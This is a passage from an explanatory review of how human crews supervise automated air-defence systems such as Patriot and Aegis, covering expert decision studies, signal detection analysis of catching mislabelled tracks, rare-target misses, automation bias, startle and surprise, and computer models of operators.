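Zachary, Ryder and Hicinbothom, in *Cognitive Task Analysis and Modeling of Decision Making in Complex Environments*, sort an expert's knowledge into four types as part of COGNET, a general framework for analysing and modelling how experts think as they work, which they adapted to naval air defence. The officer's answers fill one entry of each type:

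| Type of knowledge | Entry in the model |
|---|---|
| Perceptual (how to read a cue) | Compare a track's speed with its last few values and note a steady fall |
| Declarative (the current picture) | This track has a missile label, but it is slowing when a missile should hold its speed |
| Procedural (what to do, and when) | If the behaviour contradicts the label and there is time for a call, doubt the label and seek a second source |
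| Action (how to carry it out) | Ask the neighbouring unit by radio what it sees at that position |

The entries predict that the officer will question a missile label on a slowing track and accept it on a steady one, and that an operator without the perceptual entry will accept the label in both cases. But the interview has not established how much slowing is enough, or what the officer would do while watching six other tracks. Zachary and colleagues wanted a model that could predict decisions in any scenario, so the modeller has to fill such gaps with further incidents or experiments.

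The modeller must also avoid inferring too much from the answer. Hutchins and colleagues note that a low-flying aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information, so slowing is evidence against the missile label but does not show that the aircraft is friendly. The procedural entry is therefore only an instruction for the operator to doubt the label.

### The Navy's TADMUS programme

The US Navy created the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS, after the Vincennes shootdown. Hutchins and colleagues also cite the attack on USS Stark, whose commander had judged that an approaching aircraft was not a threat. The programme therefore had to address both firing on a harmless aircraft and failing to respond to a hostile one, since a display or training course that only made officers slower to fire could have made a repeat of the Stark attack more likely.

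Researchers concentrated on the two people who run an air-defence engagement aboard an Aegis cruiser, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller analysed 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was happening. They attributed about 87 per cent of those judgements to matching features of the situation with a familiar pattern, and the other 13 per cent to building a story.

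The remaining 80 decisions concerned what to do, and only 20 were meant to settle the incident. Officers made the other 60 to gather information, manage resources or put themselves in a better position. They compared several options in about 5 per cent of cases. These figures support Klein's description of how experts decide, but they depend on how the analysts coded each decision and do not show how often the recognised pattern was correct.

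An unknown aircraft is hard to classify because its measurements overlap with those of many others. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a greater potential threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. With complete data, an officer would use about twelve variables, including course, speed, radar emissions and country of origin. Two or three of them are rarely enough to classify the aircraft. Officers also learn from its response to warnings and the direction and rate of change in its movements.

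Such changes were hard to see on the ships' displays because officers had to remember earlier numbers while switching between several aircraft. Morrison and colleagues report that officers in the simulator confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered descending aircraft as climbing and climbing aircraft as descending. These errors resemble both explanations of the false altitude reports on Vincennes.

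#### The baseline test

Hutchins and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how experienced officers performed with existing displays. Twelve serving officers worked in six pairs in a simulated combat information centre, where other Navy personnel played the supporting crew. Each pair faced four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest and many others in the background.

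The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. Across the six teams and four scenarios, the mean was 14 such errors and the range was 9 to 22. Officers carried out about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required, and most of their errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to defend the ship when one came within firing range. Three naval experts largely agreed on how to rank the teams by number of errors.

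Only two of the errors involved firing on an aircraft. The researchers counted both because the officers had skipped identification or warnings before firing, and did not claim that the officers should have held fire. The experiment therefore shows a lot about how workload makes experienced officers miss steps, but very little about how often they would shoot down a friendly or civil aircraft.

#### The decision-support display

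The team then built a display around the ways officers already made decisions. A graph showed how each aircraft's height and range had changed, so that nobody had to remember earlier numbers. A timeline showed which actions the crew had taken and which were due. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. This panel was meant to help officers notice when an assessment depended on too many assumptions.

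Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual equipment plus the new display and two with the usual equipment alone, and the researchers varied the order to limit practice effects. Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were looking at the display, and in 66 per cent of the checks they were.

Teams using the display sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results suggest that the display helped with the memory problems found in the baseline test, but they do not establish that it would stop teams from shooting down a friendly aircraft. The designers expected the evidence panel to help with that, but they could not measure each panel's effect separately.

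One panel, the most direct attempt to support pattern matching, used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat. The officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers removed it. The officers may have preferred to see an aircraft's behaviour and judge the match themselves. In a later account of the work, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) say that researchers still have much to learn about designing such displays and training people to use them.

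### Routine and adaptive expertise

An operator can recognise only patterns learned through training or experience. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, apply Klein's model to Patriot and distinguish two levels of skill. Crews with routine expertise perform reliably when a situation is what it appears to be. Crews with adaptive expertise can also notice when a change in the situation makes the drill unsuitable and work out what to do instead. In Klein's model, a routine expert has learned the patterns and actions but may not recognise when an expectation has failed.

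The Army's entry-level certificate for Patriot crews tested routine expertise. Many of the people Hawley and Mares interviewed called it a "learners permit". After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

Hawley and Mares cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) found that an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for a similar post. American air traffic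 controllers who handled long-distance flights took 28 to 40 months to qualify.

The comparison suggests that American Patriot crews had little time to develop deep knowledge of their system. It does not show that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns, because the researchers compared preparation times, not error rates. They say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic authority necessarily has the right answer.

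Hawley and colleagues say a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and learn to beat it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing scenarios that include surprises crews have not been told about. But crews soon come to expect a surprise once it is part of the standard syllabus. A crew that has practised the false missile track of 2003 many times may learn to spot that one fault without getting better at doubting the system's labels in general.

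Trainees also need chances to fail. Klein and Linda Pierce argue that people build better mental models when they make mistakes and find out why, and they call the overconfidence that comes from drills "experiosclerosis". Automation can reduce these chances. If software filters out the raw information and shows only its conclusion, new operators may never learn which cues led to it. Operators who have worked only with filtered displays may also have fewer cues to report in a cognitive task analysis.

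#### What Patriot crews see as the main problems

More than a decade later, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. Incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9, followed by difficulty combining critical information, at 5.6. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, and its most common score was 1.

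Most interviewees said the Army now stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that crews would not simply accept a firing recommendation. Highly experienced soldiers were less sure and thought operators could still rely too much on the system in other ways, especially if they had memorised procedures without understanding them. Air-defence warrant officers, who specialise in the system, also ranked automation bias higher than other groups did, though the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

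Automation bias may rank low because training has reduced it, or because people who have it find it hard to notice. Interviews cannot show which explanation is right because they record only what soldiers believe about their performance. The two top-ranked problems could also cause automation bias, since an operator who does not know how a fault affects the radar has little reason to question its output.

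Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and what effects a change in its settings will have later. They also want evaluators to score the skills behind a decision, not just its result. A score based only on results would treat a crew that held fire on a friendly aircraft because it recognised the deviation the same as one that held fire because it reacted too slowly.

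### What experts cannot report

Experts cannot describe everything they do, because much of a skill becomes automatic with practice. When asked to explain a decision, they may offer a plausible reason that played no part in it. The officer in the invented example might sincerely say she noticed the slowing when she had reacted to something else, such as an unusual position. Many experts have also never met the rare event a modeller wants to understand, so they can only guess how they would respond.

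Researchers can partly answer this objection by creating the incident in a simulator, recording what operators look at, say and do, and using the recording to guide the interview. In Morrison and colleagues' study, conversations in the simulator broadly supported the earlier finding from real incidents that officers mostly matched features to familiar patterns and then chose from planned responses. This agreement is useful but not fully independent evidence, because researchers who shared the same theory interpreted both the incidents and the conversations.

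An experiment that changes one cue gives a stronger test. In the invented example, researchers could give two groups of similar officers the same scenario, except that the track slows for one group and holds its speed for the other. If both groups questioned the label equally often, slowing would not explain the decision, even if the officers later said it did. The method cannot test how officers respond to a fault that nobody has thought to include in a scenario.

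### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters can often meet these conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally cannot. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

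Air defence meets the conditions better for some judgements than for others. Friendly and civil aircraft often follow regular routes, and a crew that watches them for months can usually find out what each one was. An experienced operator's feeling that a track is not behaving like normal traffic may therefore deserve considerable trust. A feeling that the track is a missile deserves less, because most operators have seen far more simulated missiles than real ones, and an enemy can change how its weapons behave. For this reason, a model should treat noticing a deviation and identifying its cause as separate skills.

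Commanders can improve the feedback crews receive. Hawley and colleagues describe organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, that study near misses as signs of a wider problem. An air-defence unit could do the same by finding out what each doubtful track was and telling the crew, including when the crew had rightly held fire.

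## Why experts miss rare deviations and how surprise slows them

An operator can know how a missile should move and still accept a wrong label on a friendly aircraft. The evidence on the screen is often ambiguous, and a crew that questioned every slightly odd track would have little time for real attacks. How readily an operator should object depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. If it is almost never wrong, even a perfectly rational operator will let some errors through. An operator who does notice an error must still recover from the surprise and work out what is happening, which leaves less time to decide.

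### Why a rational operator still misses errors

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before acting. Here the signal is a wrong machine classification, such as a friendly jet labelled as a missile. An operator who objects to a wrong label makes a catch, and one who accepts it makes a miss. Accepting a right label is a correct acceptance, and objecting to it is a false alarm, which is the operator's mistake, not the machine's.

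Signal detection theory treats the operator's impression of a label as a single number, which is higher the more suspicious the label looks. These numbers vary from label to label, but their average is higher for wrong labels than for right ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. With a d′ of zero, the operator cannot tell wrong labels from right ones. With a d′ of 2, an operator with no bias towards either answer would judge about 84 per cent of labels correctly.

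The criterion is the point on that scale above which the operator objects. Finding the best criterion means comparing what the operator stands to gain and lose. Objecting is worthwhile when

P(error | evidence) × (value of catch + cost of miss) > P(no error | evidence) × (value of correct acceptance + cost of false alarm)

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence. The operator should object when the evidence is more than β times as likely under a wrong label as under a right one, where

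β = [P(no error) / P(error)] × [(value of correct acceptance + cost of false alarm) / (value of catch + cost of miss)]

A hypothetical operator has a d′ of 2, and mishandling a wrong label matters 100 times as much as mishandling a right one. If one label in 10 is wrong, β is 9 × 1/100 = 0.09, so the operator should often object even when the evidence suggests the label is right. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, β is 999 × 1/100, or about 10, so the operator needs strong evidence to object.

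If both sets of impressions follow a normal curve and the average for right labels is zero, the criterion lies at ln(β)/d′ + d′/2, which is −0.20 in the first case and 2.15 in the second. The shares of the two curves above the criterion are the rates of catches and false alarms. The first two rows of the table show these results, and each of the other two rows changes one assumption.

| Wrong labels | d′ | Weight of wrong labels against right ones | β | Wrong labels caught | Right labels questioned |
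|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 100 to 1 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 to 1 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 999 | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 100 to 1 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |

The operator's eyesight, knowledge and diligence are the same in the first two rows, so rarity alone accounts for the drop in detection from 99 to 44 per cent. In 100,000 tracks with 100 wrong labels, this operator would miss 56 of the wrong labels and question nearly 1,600 correct ones. If the operator kept the criterion from the first row, they would catch about 99 of the 100 errors but question some 58,000 correct labels. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 100, keeping that criterion raises the weighted total from about 7,200 to more than 58,000.

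The weighting depends on the consequences of objecting. Calling a neighbouring battery does little harm when there is a minute to spare, but if a real missile will arrive in 15 seconds, a needless objection may lose the ship. With equal weights, the same operator should catch fewer than one wrong label in 100. A shorter decision window can therefore make operators accept more of the machine's labels even if their judgement is no worse.

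Operators also act on their estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Before 2003, Patriot's users believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. For an operator who takes that literally, P(error) is zero, which makes β infinite, so no evidence is strong enough to justify an objection. Petrov knew that his warning system was new and not fully reliable, so he had reason to doubt it on weaker evidence.

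Knowing when errors are likely helps more than general suspicion. Suppose half the wrong labels in the second row occur in the 1 per cent of tracks that appear during a recognisable kind of radar interference. An operator who knows this can use a low criterion for those tracks and a high one for the rest. Overall, the operator catches 64 per cent of wrong labels instead of 44, and questions 1.0 per cent of right ones instead of 1.6. This gives some support to the view of the Patriot crews interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues, who ranked incomplete understanding of the system as the most harmful problem.

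### Experiments on rare targets

Real operators do not calculate β, so we need experiments to show whether rarity affects people in this way. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people search images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

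*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 1 to 30 per cent of images contained a target and searches where about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. They could still tell targets from other objects but demanded more evidence before reporting one, as the theory predicts.

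The exact size of the shift is less certain. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean studies with weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Their analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested expert breast radiologists during their clinical work. The researchers added 50 confirmed cancers and 50 normal cases to the ordinary workload, and also had radiologists read the same cases in one sitting, according to AuntMinnie's *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that radiologists missed up to 30 per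 cent of the cancers in ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013) reports that they missed 12 per cent in the single sitting, where half the cases were cancers.

This is some of the most useful evidence for air defence, because the participants were experts doing their normal job and the same images produced different results. However, Caruso and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies of radiologists produced mixed findings on how much rarity changed radiologists' ability to detect a target and how much it changed their criterion for reporting one.

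Most laboratory studies use targets that are far more common than a friendly aircraft mislabelled as a missile. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got closer to such rates by analysing millions of searches from a phone game. Players look for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appear less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They found only 27 per cent of those very rare items but 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Because this was a game, the percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would miss an error, but the result suggests that people can keep finding common problems while missing the rarest ones.

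Caruso and colleagues describe a theory with two thresholds, one for deciding that an item is a target and another for giving up the search. Giving up too early may matter less at a weapon console than when inspecting an X-ray image, because an operator who is already watching a doubtful track does not have to find it. The first threshold still applies, because the operator has to decide whether the track looks wrong enough to question.

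Some laboratory misses may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that after many "no target" answers, people can press that button before they have finished looking. A crew that has approved hundreds of correct recommendations in drills could develop a similar habit.

### Feedback and planted targets

Operators learn from prompt feedback which cues to trust, but they can also learn that the machine is nearly always right. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report a rare target when they were told after every image whether they had been correct. Most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Telling an air-defence crew what each doubtful track turned out to be could therefore raise their sensitivity but also make them slower to object.

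The content of the feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues cite a breast-screening experiment in which feedback exaggerated participants' misses, and they became too ready to report a cancer. A commander might want to review missed and nearly missed errors in detail without giving the crew a false idea of how common they are.

A study of airport screeners offers some evidence that a period of more frequent targets can improve detection. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), officers examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers found threats more reliably in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

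*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, with and without 50 extra trials that gave feedback. Students found significantly more of the real targets with the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent in every condition. It made no significant difference whether the extra trials came in a block or were scattered among the others.

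In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra trials had contained it. Eye tracking suggested that the trials drew students' attention to the features of the planted target and did not make them search more thoroughly overall. If this also holds for weapon crews, planting false missile tracks in a training watch would help operators detect them but might do little to help them detect faults that look different.

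Airports plant fictitious threats in images of real luggage. Doing the same on a live weapon console could be dangerous, because an operator who expects test tracks might mistake a real aircraft or missile for one. It would be safer to try the method in a simulator or on a console that is not connected to the launchers. The method has also had mixed results elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in earlier work.

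Asking people to be careful or slow down has worked poorly. Becker and colleagues list several failed remedies, including a forced delay before each answer and live feedback on which parts of an image a person had not yet looked at. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Telling a crew how terrible a friendly-fire incident would be may therefore only partly offset their experience that such incidents almost never happen.

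### Long watches

Operators also have to keep watching a display on which very little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report occasional double steps, and they missed more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

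*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An air-defence console presents both kinds of information. The label on a track stays on the screen, but a change in speed or height may pass while the operator is looking at another aircraft or talking on the radio.

Detection can decline during a watch for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Tired operators may stop taking in the evidence, which lowers their sensitivity, and a break or a change of operator could restore it. Operators may also come to expect, during a quiet watch, that nothing will happen, and raise their criterion. Rest would not correct that expectation, and a replacement who has stood many similar watches may share it. Caruso and colleagues cite early vigilance experiments in which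 the frequency of signals affected only the criterion.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), Cowen and Williams, who work for a defence contractor, list monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stable periods with few critical decisions as causes of complacency about automation. They call for models of how the most experienced operators would react to rare, high-consequence events. To keep operators alert, they suggest extra tasks and regular practice with simulated critical events. They present no data on whether these measures work, and an extra task could distract an operator at a critical moment.

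### When trust becomes automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two main forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 made an error of commission. An operator who ignores an approaching missile because the computer has marked it as friendly would make an error of omission.

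Neither kind of error proves that the operator trusted the machine too much. The invented operator in the second row of the table misses 56 per cent of wrong labels while weighing the evidence perfectly. To prove automation bias, an investigator must show that the operator ignored evidence strong enough to justify an objection, or demanded more evidence than the machine's real error rate warranted. Accident reports seldom contain enough information to show either, because they rarely state how often the machine was wrong when no accident followed.

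Trust can also spread from one task or machine to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable driving system carried their level of trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. Something similar may have happened with Patriot, if its record against missiles in 1991 led users to trust it to recognise aircraft as well.

The machine may also make its own faults harder for an operator to detect. If the computer supplies the track, the label and the IFF reply, a single fault can corrupt everything on the screen, and the operator's sensitivity (d′) to that fault falls towards zero. A more suspicious operator would then raise more false alarms but catch barely any more faults.

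#### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets automatically and can work with a person in or on the loop. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training relied on rote drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify each track, even when Aegis could do so automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

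In the Army's Patriot shootdowns the computer's classification was wrong, while on the Navy's USS Vincennes Aegis was right and the crew's reports were wrong. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules, training and staffing can push operators towards trusting the machine or their own judgement, and that either tendency can lead to disaster.

The comparison makes it plausible that culture affects how much operators rely on a machine, but it is not a controlled experiment. The systems defended different things, the accidents happened 15 years apart, and Kahn and colleagues leave the effects of time pressure and workload out of their framework. Vincennes is also an uncertain example of distrust, because the crew may have believed they were following the system, whichever explanation of the false altitude reports is right.

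Distrusting a machine does not always make a crew more cautious. The Navy manual that warned about faulty IFF also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right reply. An operator could therefore distrust the equipment and still fire on a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

USS Gettysburg was also an Aegis ship, yet investigators faulted its crew for relying too heavily on technology. A service's general attitude to automation may therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular watch relies on it. Training, recent faults and what the previous watch passed on can all change how much an operator trusts the screen.

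### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes startle as an emotional and physical response to a sudden, intense event that seems threatening. The reflex usually begins within a tenth of a second, with a blink, a grimace or hunched shoulders. If the threat continues, a broader stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing.

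Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. It does not require a loud noise or any danger, so a missile track that slows down may surprise an operator without startling anyone. An explosion beside the command post may still startle a crew that has expected an attack all night.

Startle can make people act wrongly as well as late. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in *Startle Response* (2022) that pilots may delay or take inappropriate action in an emergency. According to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, the involuntary physical response comes several seconds before any rational review of what happened. In the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls and overriding the aircraft's automatic protection (*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario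 familiarity*), even though pulling back makes a stall worse.

A startled weapon crew might mistakenly fire at once in response to an alarm. A model that represents startle only as a delay would omit this error and might wrongly predict that a few more seconds would keep the crew safe.

Automation can increase surprise by hiding a problem until the machine can no longer compensate for it. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat whose computer increases engine power to hold its speed when there is a strong current or seaweed around the propeller. The boat stays on schedule, so its supervisor may see nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit, when the problem seems to appear suddenly.

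#### From one explanation to another

Psychologists call a person's current explanation of events a frame, and they call replacing it reframing. Suppose an officer is preparing to fire at a track that the computer has labelled a missile, and the track levels off and begins a wide turn. The officer first has to notice that these movements do not fit the label. In the recognition-primed decision model, this is when an expectation fails.

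Surprise should then interrupt the planned action and draw attention to the mismatch. But under stress, the officer may finish the firing drill out of habit. Even an officer who pauses may keep the old frame by explaining away the turn, for instance as a missile manoeuvring towards the ship.

If the officer doubts the frame, he or she then has to think of others. The track could be a friendly aircraft on its way home, or the computer could have joined echoes from two objects into one track. A returning aircraft should continue towards its base and may answer a radio call, while a false track may be missing from another unit's radar. The officer has to choose a check that can distinguish between these explanations in time.

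Finally, the officer has to change the action and make sure everybody else does too. Knowing that the track is friendly does not help if a launcher is still ready to fire automatically, or if a call to cease fire goes unheard, as happened around Gettysburg.

Each step takes time and can fail separately. Stress is especially likely to disrupt the middle steps because, as Chen and colleagues explain, working out what is happening takes deliberate effort. A startled officer may notice the turn as quickly as a calm one but be slower to think of another explanation.

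### Airline pilots in simulators

Pilots are among the closest civilian equivalents to weapon operators because they supervise reliable automation for long periods and must occasionally take over within seconds. Chen and colleagues tested 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator that behaved like a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot flew eight short scenarios alone. Six contained an unexpected event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning, and two were normal flights.

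The pilots also did a second task while flying. They heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared the pilots' speed and accuracy on this task in the 28 seconds after each event with their scores on the runway. Afterwards the pilots rated how startled and surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots responded to a number 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale. The difference between no startle and the highest rating would be about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no separate significant effect once the researchers had allowed for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios. They suggest their events may have been too simple to require much reframing.

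The events themselves often slowed the pilots more than startle did. After an engine failure, pilots responded about 257 milliseconds more slowly than in a normal take-off, even after allowing for their startle and surprise ratings, and their accuracy on the second task fell by an estimated 26 percentage points. The effect of a lightning strike or a blank display soon faded, but when pilots had to correct the aircraft's movement, they did worse on the second task for the full 28 seconds.

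These delays apply to simple responses to spoken numbers and do not show how long a pilot would take to diagnose a fault or change a plan. The experiment does not justify adding 49 milliseconds per point to a firing decision in an operator model. The lasting impairment may be more relevant to weapon crews, since a person busy controlling one problem has less attention for a radio message that could explain another.

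More experienced pilots slowed down less. The correlation between flying hours and delay was −0.60, but the correlation between age and delay was almost the same, and the sample of 26 pilots was too small to separate the effects of experience and age.

Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, studied more complicated problems with airline crews, 12 in a simulated Boeing 747 and 10 in an Airbus A330. The Boeing crews had to abandon a landing, deal with an autopilot that no longer followed the commanded heading, and then handle a bird strike that damaged three engines. The Airbus crews faced rising oil temperature, a lightning strike, and an autothrust fault that the researchers had invented and no manual covered. They also had to choose between airports as the weather worsened.

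The researchers used recordings to trace how crews moved between flying the aircraft, monitoring its path and reconsidering their own goals. Crews generally did better when they moved regularly between these activities and planned ahead while dealing with the immediate problem. The researchers' assessments of the crews agreed with ratings by industry experts. The findings suggest that weapon crews responding to a deviation need to check whether the engagement still makes sense, as well as complete each task quickly.

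#### Training for the unexpected

Routine practice can give a misleading picture of how pilots will respond to unexpected emergencies. Woltjer and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Casner and colleagues in which pilots struggled, and differed greatly from one another, when familiar emergencies came unexpectedly and in a different form than in routine training. Skills they had memorised did not transfer well to the new setting. This result fits Hawley and Mares's distinction between routine and adaptive expertise among missile crews.

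Aircraft designers have made a similar mistake about pilots. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable. When the software activated wrongly on three flights, the pilots responded in different ways, and two of the flights ended in crashes. Boeing had based its hazard assessment on assumptions about pilots that amounted to an operator model, and American investigators found that the pilots' responses did not match those assumptions.

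Varied training may prepare people better. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that unexpected events in training help pilots think flexibly and handle a wider range of problems. Field, Boland and colleagues developed a technique for managing startle and surprise, and a training session to teach it, in *Startle Effect Management*. According to *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, a summary from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), trained pilots gathered information and assessed the situation better after unexpected events. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone.

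The study suggests that a crew can practise a general way of responding to surprise without rehearsing every possible fault. It does not show that the training prevents accidents, because the assessors scored behaviour in a simulator.

### How far the pilot results apply to weapon crews

Pilots and weapon operators must both sometimes take over from automation that usually works. Both may have to interpret conflicting information under threat, and a Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has reason to fear for its life. Startle and stress probably impair a weapon crew's thinking, as they do a pilot's.

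The size of the effect may be quite different for operators. A pilot can feel a sudden roll, move the controls and see the aircraft respond, but an operator may have only a changing number on a screen and may not learn what a track was until long after the engagement. The operator may also have to wait for someone elsewhere to answer a radio to get a second source of information, which a pilot can often get from another cockpit instrument.

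Pilots can also fall back on keeping the aircraft under control while they work out what went wrong. A weapon crew has no equally safe default, since holding fire protects a friendly jet but may let a real missile through. If the operator freezes, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Crews offer some protection in both settings. SKYbrary suggests a startle reflex is unlikely to affect both pilots at once, so one may be able to correct the other. An air-defence crew usually has more people, but its commander may depend on reports that all come from the same faulty display. The extra people help only if one of them has different information, speaks up and gets the commander's attention.

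Many of the airline pilots in these studies had spent years building their skills, while American Patriot officers could qualify much sooner. Pilots also rarely face an opponent who is trying to mislead them. Results from airline simulators may therefore overestimate how well an inexperienced crew would perform in combat.

Simulator studies also use events that pilots can hardly fail to notice. A friendly aircraft mislabelled as a missile may differ from a real missile only by a gradual loss of speed or a slightly late turn. Such a deviation will not startle operators, and it will surprise them only if they notice it. For these cases, a model must first estimate how likely the operator is to notice the deviation, and then how long the response will take.

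## Computer models that simulate an operator's decisions

Researchers have written several kinds of program that predict how an operator will respond to a deviation, such as when a track that the computer has labelled a missile turns. Some draw on interviews with experts, and others on laboratory psychology, training records or, most recently, huge collections of text. The choice of source matters most when something happens that the program's author did not anticipate.

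### COGNET's anti-air officer

Zachary and colleagues used COGNET to model the anti-air warfare coordinator, who runs air defence on an Aegis ship under its captain and tactical action officer. They recorded coordinators in a shore-based simulator during parts of four three-week training courses, capturing the screens, the voice traffic and the person at the console. The coordinators then had to return to other duties, so a second group of experts watched the recordings and explained the decisions. Part of the model is therefore based on these experts' inferences about what the coordinators were thinking.

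The model has 19 perceptual rules, which turn events on the screen or headset into entries in memory. When the radar picks up a new track, for example, a rule records its bearing, range, speed and altitude. The memory is a "blackboard" with six panels for information such as the tracks in the area, the state of the ship's equipment, and possible threats. The model also has ten tasks, including "evaluate track" and "take track", which means engaging the track. Each task has a formula for its priority and a trigger, which is a condition that the blackboard's contents must meet. Whenever the blackboard changes, the model checks every trigger and works on the triggered task with the highest priority. An interrupted task waits until its priority is highest again.

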